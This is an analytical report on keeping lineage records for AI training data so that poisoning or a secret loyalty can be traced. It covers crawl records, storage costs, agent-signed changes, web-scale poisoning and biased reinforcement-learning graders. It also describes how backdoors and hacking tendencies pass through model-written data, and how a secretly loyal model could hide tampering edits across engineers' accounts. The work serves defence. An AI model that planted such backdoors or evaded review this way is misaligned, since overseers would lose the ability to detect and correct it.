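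| Deduplication | Matching pages, which copy stayed, hash after removal of repeated passages | Addresses of the other copies |
| Sorting and mixing | Topic, quality band, how often to repeat the page | Reasons for the chosen weights |
| Tokenizing and packing | Tokenizer version, document number, position in the packed file | Address, date and record ID |
| Training batch | Step number, random seed, hashes of the index files | Link from the batch to the page |

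The crawl entry holds the most detail, and a developer can keep most of it. *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a recent public dataset, stores each page's address, crawl date, record ID and source file alongside the text. A vendor that runs its own crawler has to choose to keep equally detailed records. The international standard for web archives, ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), requires the record ID, date, type and length, but not a hash of the content.

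The date in the record also shows only when the crawler visited the page. *CORTEX* (2026) compares the processing pipelines behind several well-known web datasets, including FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds that none extracts details such as a page's publication date. A page planted last week could therefore have the same date in the record as one published in 2009.

Most pages drop out during filtering. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion after the first filters, 9.7 billion after deduplication and 3.15 billion in the web portion of the final mix. Counts like these are worth logging at every stage, because a sudden change in them between two otherwise similar runs could mean someone loosened a filter.

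Deduplication can change where a page appears to come from. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page in each group of near-duplicates, whereas *CORTEX* describes keeping the earliest of any identical copies. If a gossip site copied the radio station's page in 2015 and changed only the header, keeping the latest copy would leave the gossip site's address in the record. An attacker could exploit this by republishing a popular article with one extra sentence and waiting for the next crawl. If the record listed every page in the group, it would show both the original and the copy.

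Olmo 3's developers also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and footers. This changes the text of the remaining pages, so their old hashes no longer match. Unless the record gives each page's hash before and after this step, nobody can connect the cleaned text to the download.

The biggest loss of source information usually comes just before training. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* explains that the software turns the text into numbers, one for each token, and joins the documents end to end in long arrays. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, which documents part of its Megatron Core training library, describes the index file that goes with the packed data. The file lists the number of documents, their lengths and their positions, but no web addresses, so the radio station's page might become document 4,118,207.

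From there to the batch, documents can be traced again. In NVIDIA's example, a document of 1,536 tokens goes into a run with sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first 1,024 tokens fill one sample, and the remaining 512 share the next sample with the start of another document. The software then shuffles the samples, so the document's two parts will probably reach the model at different times. But a random seed and a few index files determine the shuffle, so anyone who keeps those can work out which documents were in the batch at step 60,000, for example, without having stored the batch.

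The inputs to that calculation have to stay fixed. MaxText, an open-source training library, computes a fingerprint of the file list, the tokenizer and the sequence length. If any of these changed, a restarted run would "silently produce different batches". A vendor that logged the seed but not this fingerprint might later reconstruct the wrong batch without noticing.

Tracing document 4,118,207 to its source therefore requires a table that links the two. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) built one, mainly so that developers could find and remove the work of an author who had withdrawn permission. The software adds an entry to the table as each document enters the packed file. The entries are in the same order as the documents, so a document's position in the file shows which entry gives its source. On 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, recording these entries slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with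 one common toolkit and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another, Datatrove, where it also added 23% to 33% to storage. The slowdown with Datatrove reached 41% on source code from the Linux kernel, because the files were small and quick to process and the extra work was a larger share of the total.

They slow data preparation, which costs far less than training, so even the worst slowdown looks affordable. Timing is a bigger constraint. Xue's tool can't add sources to a dataset that a developer has packed without them, so a government that asks for this level of detail after buying a model may be too late. Even Olmo 3's developers, who publish far more than most, describe the training mixes they released as "reconstructions" of the data sampled during the runs.

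### How much detail to keep

Banerjee and Aarne think AI companies should record which model generated each synthetic sample, along with stable source addresses and timestamps for pretraining data. They also want companies to log every filter and transformation, so that investigators who find poisoned data can work out how it got through. Outside suppliers might provide a chain of custody for the data they sell, though Banerjee and Aarne say methods for this need more research.

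Other items on the list protect the data and the filters. Companies would keep datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite, hold copies in several places and rehash them periodically. More than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset or filter. Staff would plant known malicious samples to check that the filters caught them. Each checkpoint would have a signed record of its data sources, settings and test results, and a log would show who approved the final model for release and what testing preceded the approval.

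The most demanding item is a snapshot at every gradient step (after each batch). It could include the weights before and after the step, the batch, the random seeds and the internal state of the training software. Banerjee and Aarne expect "major storage bottlenecks", and a rough calculation supports this.

One of their examples is a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data, or about 87 billion documents at 1,150 tokens each. We also assume that the run has 100,000 steps and that each parameter takes 2 bytes, so one copy of the weights takes 10 terabytes.

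| What the vendor keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of every document | 87 billion × 32 bytes | 2.8 terabytes |
| Address, date and other source details | 87 billion × about 500 bytes | 44 terabytes |
| Every batch in full | 100 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 400 terabytes |
| Weights every 1,000 steps | 100 × 10 terabytes | 1,000 terabytes (1 petabyte) |
| Weights at every step | 100,000 × 10 terabytes | 1,000,000 terabytes (1 exabyte) |

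The hashes would fit on one ordinary hard drive. An exabyte of weights would fill 100,000 10-terabyte drives, one for every step, and keeping the gradients and the rest of the training state too would take several times as many. The batches take much less space than the weights because together they are just the training data, and a vendor that keeps the seed and indexes doesn't need to store that data again.

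Hashing the weights at every step and then discarding them would save storage, since 100,000 hashes take only 3.2 megabytes. But to check a hash, an auditor would have to repeat the training up to that step and get exactly the same numbers. The hashes wouldn't be much use until auditors can do this, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that can be replicated exactly.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) divides data sources into six levels of detail: the open web, datasets, documents, passages, sentences and single tokens. For pretraining, documents are the practical level. A vendor can keep a hash and source details for each document, an attestation for each stage, the seed and indexes that fix the order of the batches, and a signed checkpoint every thousand steps or so. These records total a little over a petabyte. Nearly all of that is checkpoints, which Banerjee and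 Aarne note developers routinely save anyway, so the new storage is closer to 50 terabytes, plus the space needed to store the text itself.

The lineage record has some gaps. A web address does not establish who wrote the page, and if someone tampers with the weights between two checkpoints, the vendor will have only the copies from before and after. The record still contains far more information than a bill of materials that lists the whole crawl as one item.

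### Recording whether a person or an AI agent made a change

Every attestation has to name whoever carried out the step, which is harder now that AI systems write most of the code at some laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. If an agent works through an engineer's account and signs with the engineer's key, the log will contain only the engineer's name. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating SLSA records, in-toto statements or bills of materials as proof of human authority.

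Suppose an investigator finds that the threshold on a quality filter dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 one night. If an engineer made the change, the investigator can ask why and look through the engineer's other work. If an AI agent made it, the engineers may not know about it, so the investigator needs to know which version of which model was running, what instructions it had, who started it and whether anyone read the change before it took effect.

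The investigator would also want to see every other change the same model version made, including those made through other engineers' accounts. A secretly loyal model tampering with its successor's training might spread the work over dozens of small edits under different names. A log that listed only the account holders would make those edits look unrelated. Such a log could also make a two-person approval rule meaningless, because one agent could write a change and another agent could approve it from a second engineer's account.

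Vendors could give each agent its own signing key and record the model version and instructions with every signature. For human approvals, they could require the engineer to touch a physical security key, so that an agent with access to the engineer's files couldn't sign for them. The engineer might still approve a change without reading it, so the entry should also include who reviewed the change and what they checked.

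## Source records for web-scale pretraining data

A vendor could feasibly keep source details for every pretraining document, but a government reviewing them would face billions of entries. The web portion of Olmo 3's final mix alone had 3.15 billion documents. If someone had poisoned 250 of them, only about one entry in 12.6 million would describe a poisoned document.

What an entry can tell the inspector depends on the question. Take an essay about a disputed border on the website of a small think tank. The inspector might want to know:

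- the address of the page and when the crawler captured it
- the exact bytes the crawler received
- who wrote the essay
- why they wrote it

A vendor can accurately record a page's address, when it was collected and the bytes retrieved. It usually can't establish who wrote the page and can almost never establish the writer's purpose, which matters most if the concern is that the model has a secret loyalty.

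### What an entry can establish

A crawler can record the address and time of each request with almost no extra work. But an address doesn't identify an owner. If a think tank closes and stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and publish at the same address. A website can also send one page to a crawler and another to human visitors, so the crawl record is evidence only of what the crawler received.

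The time of capture is useful evidence if someone other than the vendor holds the archive. Nobody writing in 2013 could have aimed an essay at a model that a ministry would buy in 2026, so if a vendor can match its text to a copy that Common Crawl made in 2013, the buyer can largely stop worrying about that text. Capture dates don't give the same assurance for recent pages, which a model needs in order to know about recent events.

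A hash of the raw download can verify which bytes were collected, but authorship is much harder to establish. An essay may have a byline, but anyone can type a name, and a language model may have written the text. Sites that keep edit histories provide better evidence. Wikipedia lists the account behind each revision, and code repositories list an author for each change. However, many of these accounts are pseudonymous. In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, authors enter their own names, so a name proves little unless the author also signs the change.

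A web archive cannot reliably record an author's purpose, because an essay's text would be the same whether the author was sincere or a foreign ministry had paid for it. Comparing many entries sometimes reveals purpose. If 300 websites appeared in the same week with the same odd paragraph about a border, an analyst would have good reason to be suspicious, and could search for such patterns using the archived addresses and capture times. But a news agency's article can also appear on hundreds of newspaper sites within hours, so the analyst can use the pattern only to decide which sites to investigate.

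### How text loses its origin

Even a page's address can be misleading about where its text came from, because people often copy pages and deduplication may keep the copy and discard the original, as it could in Olmo 3's pipeline.

Text extraction can also combine several authors' writing into one document. A newspaper's web page might contain a reporter's article and 200 comments from strangers. If the extraction software keeps the comments, it stores them with the article under the newspaper's address, and a vendor that trusts the newspaper will trust the comments too.

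Licensed data can be hard to trace, even though having a contract and a company to hold responsible makes it look safer. A seller might deliver two million articles as one file, listing itself as the source and giving only the delivery date. If the seller bought half of them from another aggregator, the AI vendor could be several steps from the original publishers without knowing it. The vendor can ask for the web address and date of every article, but a seller may regard its list of sources as a trade secret.

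Deals like these are private, so the available measurements come from public datasets. An important early audit was *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), in which legal and AI experts traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections from their original sources, such as web pages or human-written text, to the packages that developers download. Many datasets had no explicit licence, and some had a more permissive licence than their sources seemed to allow. Developers have since moved on to newer data, so the audit is now mainly a record of the situation in 2023.

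For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected every model with at least one user "like" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets. They added the earlier models these were built from, for a total of 152,246. They could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to a training dataset. Developers had named 12,514 different datasets, but the researchers couldn't match nearly a fifth of those names to anything on the site.

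They also found that only 27.59% of models kept the copyright notice when trained on a dataset that came with its full licence and a notice naming the owner. Applications built on similarly well-documented models kept the model's notice in 5.75% of cases. Copyright notices are a useful comparison for records of origin because the licences require people to pass them on. Developers who drop a required notice probably won't pass on crawl dates that nobody has asked for.

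Medical datasets can also lack good source records. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, gives four well-known public datasets an average of 8% for provenance and 29% overall. Three of the four had no record of who labelled each image, with what tool or when. The sample is tiny, and low scores were likely because the datasets are older than the standard. Still, a buyer of a medical system would want the missing details.

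Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a dataset's history afterwards. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that traces a recent fine-tuning dataset back through the older datasets it drew on. This is difficult because the documentation is informal and varies between datasets. The resulting history is useful for research, but it depends on what developers chose to write down, so an attacker could leave out a poisoned source.

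All these audits cover packaged datasets with a name and a maintainer. A web crawl is probably harder to document well, because most of the people who wrote the pages don't know they are supplying data to anyone.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

A source list can be accurate when it is published and wrong by the time a developer uses it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image datasets that their maintainers distribute as lists. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, each list gives the address of each image and a label or caption, but not the image. Developers download the images themselves, so whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what they receive.

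Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and old lists contain many lapsed names. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 someone could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. That is roughly 40,000 images, and earlier experiments had planted backdoors with a similar share. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets studied. The researchers found no sign that anyone was doing this.

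Datasets that include the content itself have a related weakness. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English edition twice a month, on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism, but any bad edit copied before they remove it stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% of articles in the other languages they examined. They made no edits to test this. Account bans and limits on rapid editing would lower the figures, but an attacker would need to alter far less than 6.5% of articles.

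For the lists, they recommended publishing a hash of each image alongside its address, so that a developer can discard anything that has changed. This solves one problem completely and leaves several others untouched:

| What happens | Does checking the hash help? |
|---|---|
| Someone buys a lapsed domain and replaces the image | Yes, if the developer's software checks the hash |
| The site's owner resizes the image | No, because the developer discards a harmless image |
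| Someone vandalises a Wikipedia article just before the copy | No, because the hash matches the vandalised text |
| Someone publishes a poisoned page before the crawler's first visit | No, because there is no earlier clean version |
| The maintainer gives different customers different lists | Only if the customers compare their lists |

Hash checks can reject many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in one dataset, as downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, probably mostly because of resizing and similar changes. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

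Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, and six more added them after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download tool. Text datasets mostly avoid the problem because public ones, such as Ultra FineWeb L1, include the text itself, and a vendor with its own crawler downloads each page at the moment it records the address. For language models, the remaining danger is text that was already poisoned when the crawler downloaded it. Carlini and colleagues say that Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy to check it against and no curator who could spot malicious edits.

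Waiting before using a copy of web data can catch bad edits that hashes can't. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding back a Wikipedia copy for a day, and applying trusted editors' corrections in the meantime, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A vendor could get some of the same benefit by recording the revision number of each Wikipedia article it collects, checking a month later which revisions editors had reversed, and removing those before training.

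### The DeepSeek R1 case

Source records are more urgently needed if poisoned web text has already changed a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 episode, in which Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text in public code repositories, as proof that such attacks are "already happening in the wild". Their only citation is a post that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes mainly from the person who says the attack worked.

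The evidence for the three claims in that account is uneven. Anyone can check that Pliny put the text in public repositories. It is much harder to check whether DeepSeek trained R1 on it, because DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its training data. Even if the text was in the training data, it may not have caused the model to drop its guardrails. Prompts that defeat one model's guardrails often defeat those of other models that were not trained on them. If the chatbot was searching the web at the time, it could also have retrieved the text from the repositories.

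Banerjee's separate post about Grok 4 fits poorly with the DeepSeek account and also casts some doubt on it. The account could still be true, because code repositories are a standard source of training data and experiments with a few hundred documents suggest that one person could plant a simple trigger. But the public evidence is too weak to be called "proof", and a government shouldn't base a purchasing rule on it.

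A source record could help settle part of this dispute. If DeepSeek had kept the address and version of every repository it used, it could have looked up Pliny's in minutes and confirmed or ruled out the second claim. To test the third, researchers would need to compare R1 with a model trained without the text, or estimate which examples influenced the behaviour.

### Models with published training data

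Some developers already publish everything they train on, which is the best available test of whether detailed source records are practical.

The most recent example is Ai2, the non-profit research institute that made Olmo 3. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released the training data, the code, the test results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 steps. At 2 bytes per parameter, the checkpoints would take up less than 10 terabytes even if they were all as big as the largest model.

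Pretraining covered up to 5.07 trillion tokens, and two later stages added 100 billion each. The largest model took about a week on 16 machines with eight GPUs each, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the training run would cost a little over $100,000, excluding staff, failed experiments and data preparation. A small agency could in principle pay for a documented model of this size.

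Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). CSCS (2026) describes it as one of the world's largest fully open language models. According to *Apertus* (2026), the original models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the developers trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. The model card, *apertus v1.5 8b*, states that they used only fully open training data. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the project documents its data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles.

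Common Pile, a dataset from 2025, is more selective. It contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including books, research papers and public code. Its creators trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, though those were already old by 2025.

These projects suggest that documentation doesn't make a model much worse than others of its size. Olmicro's largest model scored 56.5 on Ai2's benchmark suite, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, which is slightly larger and trained on more than twice as many tokens. Apertus's developers also report results comparable to those of similar-sized models.

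However, none of these models comes close to the leading closed ones, so an agency that insisted on published training data would have to accept a much weaker model. Ai2 compared Olmicro only with other open models. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

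Most of this gap probably comes from size and money. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a frontier model has about 70 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus and about six times as much training data. Keeping source details for six times as much text would be tedious but feasible. A vendor's stronger objections are likely to be legal and commercial, because copyright holders could see from published records what text it had used, and competitors could see how it had chosen that text. Both objections are to publishing the records, and a vendor could keep records without publishing them.

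Open data has helped researchers learn how models acquire abilities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes one team that traced social reasoning to writing with a lot of dialogue. But a dataset can be open to inspection without anyone having inspected it. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to get through Apertus's original 15 trillion tokens. That a model's training data is open is therefore weak evidence that the data contains no poisoned text.

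### A filter on sources or an inventory

A vendor could use source records to decide which sources to trust, or keep them as an inventory in case someone later needs to look something up.

Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that access controls and encryption don't deal with poisoned training data, because the data can be bad before anyone secures it. He says developers will need better filters for that. He also recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, in which developers check that the organisations providing their data have good security.

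That is sensible advice for dealing with a company that sells datasets, since an AI vendor can interview, audit and drop it. The millions of people whose pages end up in a crawl have no contract with the vendor and nothing to audit. For crawled data, the closest equivalent is a list of approved sites, such as government archives, scientific journals and established publishers. An attacker with a new website couldn't get onto such a list and would have to compromise an approved site or persuade it to publish the text. This would improve on accepting anything that passes an automated quality filter.

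But approved sites also carry text from strangers. Almost any list would include Wikipedia and the big code-hosting sites, where Pliny reportedly planted the text for DeepSeek R1. Leaving these sites out would make the model noticeably worse. Even Common Pile, which is limited to 30 sources, includes public code that outsiders can contribute to.

A narrower list might also skew the data. Apertus's developers respect website owners' requests not to train on their pages. If many reputable newspapers opt out while propaganda sites stay in, propaganda becomes a larger share of the remaining text about politics. A vendor that follows such requests should check how they change its mix of sources on subjects where a foreign state has an interest.

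A strict filter is more practical for the smaller stages of pretraining. Olmicro's midtraining run used 100 billion curated tokens, about 2% of the largest model's total. A vendor could limit a run of that size to suppliers it had checked and use the open web for the main run. Poisoned text from the main run could still affect the model, but outsiders could not easily add text to the curated data.

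The source record for the main pretraining run is mostly an inventory. If researchers discovered in 2027 that a foreign intelligence service had been running 400 fake local news sites, a vendor with good records could find out the same day how many documents from those sites it had used, in which runs and at what weight. A vendor without them might never find out. The inventory would not have helped a buyer identify the sites at the time of purchase, because they would have been unmarked in a list of billions of addresses.

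A buyer would learn more at that point from a few figures calculated from the record:

- the share of tokens from sites where anyone can post or edit
- the share that matches an independent archive from before a certain year
- the share from sellers who provided no original addresses

These figures would let a ministry compare vendors on how easily an outsider could have tampered with the training data, which it can't do from a description such as "publicly available web pages". They wouldn't show that a model was clean, and they would give almost no information about the risk from an insider, who could add poisoned text under the address of a respectable site.

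## Records for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model-generated data

Most of a model's training text comes from web crawls, but someone planting a secret loyalty would probably prefer to tamper with the later stages of training, which shape how the model responds to users. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned web text could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes in behaviour than such an indirect method allows. Most of the data used in these later stages is private, so an attacker usually has to be an insider or a supplier.

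Fine-tuning data is mostly easier for a vendor to document than a crawl, since the vendor knows whom it paid and can ask them questions. Reinforcement learning data is harder to document, because much of it doesn't exist until training starts, and the harmful part may be a pattern in the scores.

### How much data there is

Some fine-tuning sets are small enough for one person to read. *SETA* (2026), which describes practice tasks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal, reports improving an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,112 recorded attempts by another model, Kimi-K2.5. *Tmax* (2026), which concerns the same kind of agent, reports collecting 16,500 usable recordings by having a Qwen model make eight attempts in each of about 2,200 environments.

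Commercial developers use more data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the sizes of several datasets used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model with public weights. One fine-tuning set contained 14,169 recordings of a model answering questions about videos. For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA added 2,847 competitive-programming problems, and a separate run on reasoning used 25,600 examples. In one experiment, NVIDIA fine-tuned on about 33 billion tokens of agent data, which would take about 190 years to read non-stop.

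A vendor can record who or what wrote each example, who reviewed it and when, even though nobody will read all the examples. At 500 bytes per entry, the records for a million examples would take up half a gigabyte.

A dataset can have far more entries than distinct prompts. DAPO, a public reinforcement-learning dataset, has about 1.7 million entries because it repeats each prompt 100 times. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that removing the repeats left 17,391 prompts. A record should give both figures, because repetition raises a prompt's influence on the model.

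Vendors often split fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into more than two stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, has eight consecutive stages: one of fine-tuning, six of reinforcement learning on different skills, and a final one based on human preferences. Each stage needs its own entry, since a few thousand examples added at the seventh could change what the model learned at the first.

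### What a reinforcement-learning record must hold

In NVIDIA's training run for reasoning, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 tasks. The software scored the answers, adjusted the weights and moved on to the next 256 tasks. After 80 rounds, the model had written 327,680 answers, which were training data just as the tasks were.

Saving the answers takes little storage. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 131,072 tokens, the total would have been about 43 billion tokens, or 172 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. Tasks that involve images or have the model operate software would take more.

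Saving the model's answers is also necessary, because the seed and index files that reconstruct a pretraining batch aren't enough to reconstruct them. Each answer depends on the exact weights that generated it, and the software often uses a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. In this run NVIDIA allowed copies up to two updates old. A tiny numerical difference can also change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Each saved answer therefore needs a label showing which version of the model generated it.

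| Item | What to keep | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | Text, author, number of repeats | Someone repeats a slanted task hundreds of times |
| Environments | Hash of the software the model worked in, its tools, any internet access | A search tool returns poisoned pages |
| Grading code | Every version, with the name of whoever changed it | A test rewards insecure code |
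| Reward models and AI judges | Exact version, instructions, reference answers, training data if known | The judge prefers one country's position |
| Human ratings | The answers compared, their order, the choice, a code for the rater | One rater consistently favours a principal |
| Sampled answers | Full text, tool use, score, model version, whether the software discarded it | Someone removes answers that criticise the principal |
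| Random seeds | Seeds for task order and sampling | Someone picks the task order by hand |
| Mid-run changes | Old and new setting, step, person, reason | Someone swaps the grader for 20 steps and then restores it |

Developers routinely make changes during a training run, which makes a malicious change easier to hide. NVIDIA raised the maximum answer length from 80,000 to 128,000 tokens partway through the main run for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model. Staff also choose which checkpoint to keep. NVIDIA kept the checkpoint from step 60 in one run and the one from update 80 in another, and it chose at least the first by its test scores. An insider who had poisoned a run to instil a loyalty could argue for whichever checkpoint had learned it best, so the record should include the candidate checkpoints and their scores.

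### How a grader could favour a principal

A biased grader can teach a model to favour someone even if every task and every answer looks harmless. Many reinforcement-learning methods score a group of answers to the same task and subtract the group's average from each score. Training makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Mehta and Chen (2026), of the labelling firm Surge AI, used such a method in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* and discarded any group whose answers all earned the same score.

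Suppose a model is asked to summarise the arguments about a gas pipeline from a neighbouring state, and it writes 16 equally good summaries, eight of them slightly more favourable to the neighbour. A fair grader scores all 16 at 0.80, so the software discards the group and the model learns nothing from it. A biased grader scores the favourable eight at 0.82 and the rest at 0.80. Each summary is now 0.01 above or below the average of 0.81, so the software keeps the group, and the model learns only the grader's bias from it.

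Over thousands of tasks, that could add up to a consistent bias towards the neighbour. If the grader added the bonus only when the user seemed to work for a foreign ministry, the bias might appear only with such users. An inspector would find ordinary tasks, answers written by the model, and scores that look reasonable.

Whoever writes the marking criteria has similar power. In two of Mehta and Chen's five datasets, the reward was (c + 0.5a) / 1.5, where c is the share of criteria that the answer met and a is 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, an answer that meets nine earns 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6, and one that meets all ten earns 1. A contractor's expert could add "mentions the neighbour's record of reliable deliveries" to the pipeline task as the tenth criterion. A reviewer might well think it sensible, but an otherwise perfect summary that left it out would lose 40%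 of its reward.

Nobody has shown that a loyalty can be planted this way in a commercial model, but Mehta and Chen's results suggest that graders can shape habits in unexpected ways. They trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Nemotron 3.5 Super, each on one dataset. On an instruction-following test, the adapter trained on complicated requests used unrequested bold type in 5.8% of answers, compared with 17.1% for the original model. Mehta and Chen attribute this to caution about anything a strict reader might count against an answer. The same caution made the adapter worse at indenting lines as requested.

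Training also affected work that the training data didn't cover. One adapter was trained only on questions about PDF documents. On a test of office tasks, such as sending statements to clients, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the original model, but it also broke at least one of the task's rules 40.0% of the time, up from 34.7%. An inspector who read the PDF questions would have had little reason to expect either change. For the adapter trained on office tools, whose grader penalized forbidden changes, the rate of rule-breaking fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

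The record therefore has to cover where the grader itself came from. Mehta and Chen had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge the answers for four of their datasets, and NVIDIA had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge mathematics and science answers in its reasoning run. A judge has little room for bias when it compares a number with a reference answer, but much more when it grades ordinary conversation. To grade conversation, NVIDIA trained its own reward model, a variant of an earlier one, and compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. A complete entry would include the earlier reward model, the human preferences behind both versions, the criteria and Gemma's answers.

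If the judge model runs on another company's servers, the vendor can't hash the model's weights, but it can save the version name, the date, the instructions and every score. An auditor could then have a different judge model score the same answers and check whether the disagreements cluster around one country or person.

Honest mistakes would make that comparison harder. When AI agents audited the marking criteria for one of Surge AI's published tests, they judged that 49 criteria were broken and another 27 needed clearer instructions. An auditor could easily mistake a deliberately slanted criterion for another error, unless the record named its author and the auditor checked what else that person had written.

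### Data written by other models

AI models now write much of the data used for fine-tuning. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used Kimi K3 to answer mathematics and science problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro to write mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 to solve programming problems. All three models are Chinese, and NVIDIA discloses their use.

The name of the model that generated the data matters because a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed this in the owl experiment and called it subliminal learning. In their tests, it depended on the "teacher" that wrote the data and the "student" that trained on it sharing a base model, so an investigator would need to know which model was the teacher.

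A fondness for owls is very different from a secret loyalty. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred something somewhat closer to one, a backdoor. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt included a woman's name, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt had a woman's name, and never when it had a man's name or none. Those students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. When students learned from the written numbers alone, the effect was weaker and took 4.5 million sequences.

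In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model learned to cheat from number sequences. The teacher and student were both Qwen3.6-27B, and the test was a chess game that a model could win only by hacking it. The students tried to hack it in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers name secret loyalties as a reason for concern, but they didn't test one, and they describe their set-ups as somewhat artificial.

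The chess experiment also shows that a teacher's weights are not enough to identify it in a record. The researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations while it ran. They did not change its weights, so a hash would have matched the ordinary public model. In the owl experiment, the preference came from a written instruction, which a hash of the weights would not capture either. A useful entry needs the instructions, any adapters and the software that ran the teacher, as well as the hash of its weights.

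Researchers disagree about how much a shared base model matters. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

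*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more systematically on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group. When they came from different model families, the figure was 14%, still more than chance would explain, but the effect was usually much smaller.

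Transfer from a teacher model to a student seems much stronger when the two share a base model, but it doesn't seem to strictly require one. Most fine-tuning data is ordinary language, which earlier work found carries influence between different models more readily than numbers do. Banerjee and Aarne advise vendors to be especially careful with data written by the model they are training. That is a sensible priority, but vendors should still record the teacher's name when it comes from another model family.

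The rest of the entry is easier to specify. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's tool for generating data, lists the source items, prompts, model names, quality scores and rejected examples as useful things to keep. Rejected examples matter because a vendor usually generates more than it needs and keeps the best, so whoever controls the selection can slant the result without writing anything. NVIDIA used Gemma both to translate English documents into Indian languages and to score the translations from 0 to 100. It kept those that scored at least 75 and stored each one's source and score. NVIDIA acknowledges that Gemma may have scored its own translations too highly.

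A generation record describes how a model produced an item of training data. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, treats this as separate from the question of how the item affected the model trained on it. An investigator needs the item's generation history before trying to establish that effect.

Sometimes a teacher model influences a student model without contributing any text to its training data. Near the end of training, NVIDIA merged several specialist versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super into one. The student generated the answers, and a specialist teacher supplied the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so a log of the text would contain only the student's output. Tang and colleagues used a similar method and removed any text that mentioned the chosen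 animal. The preference for that animal still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

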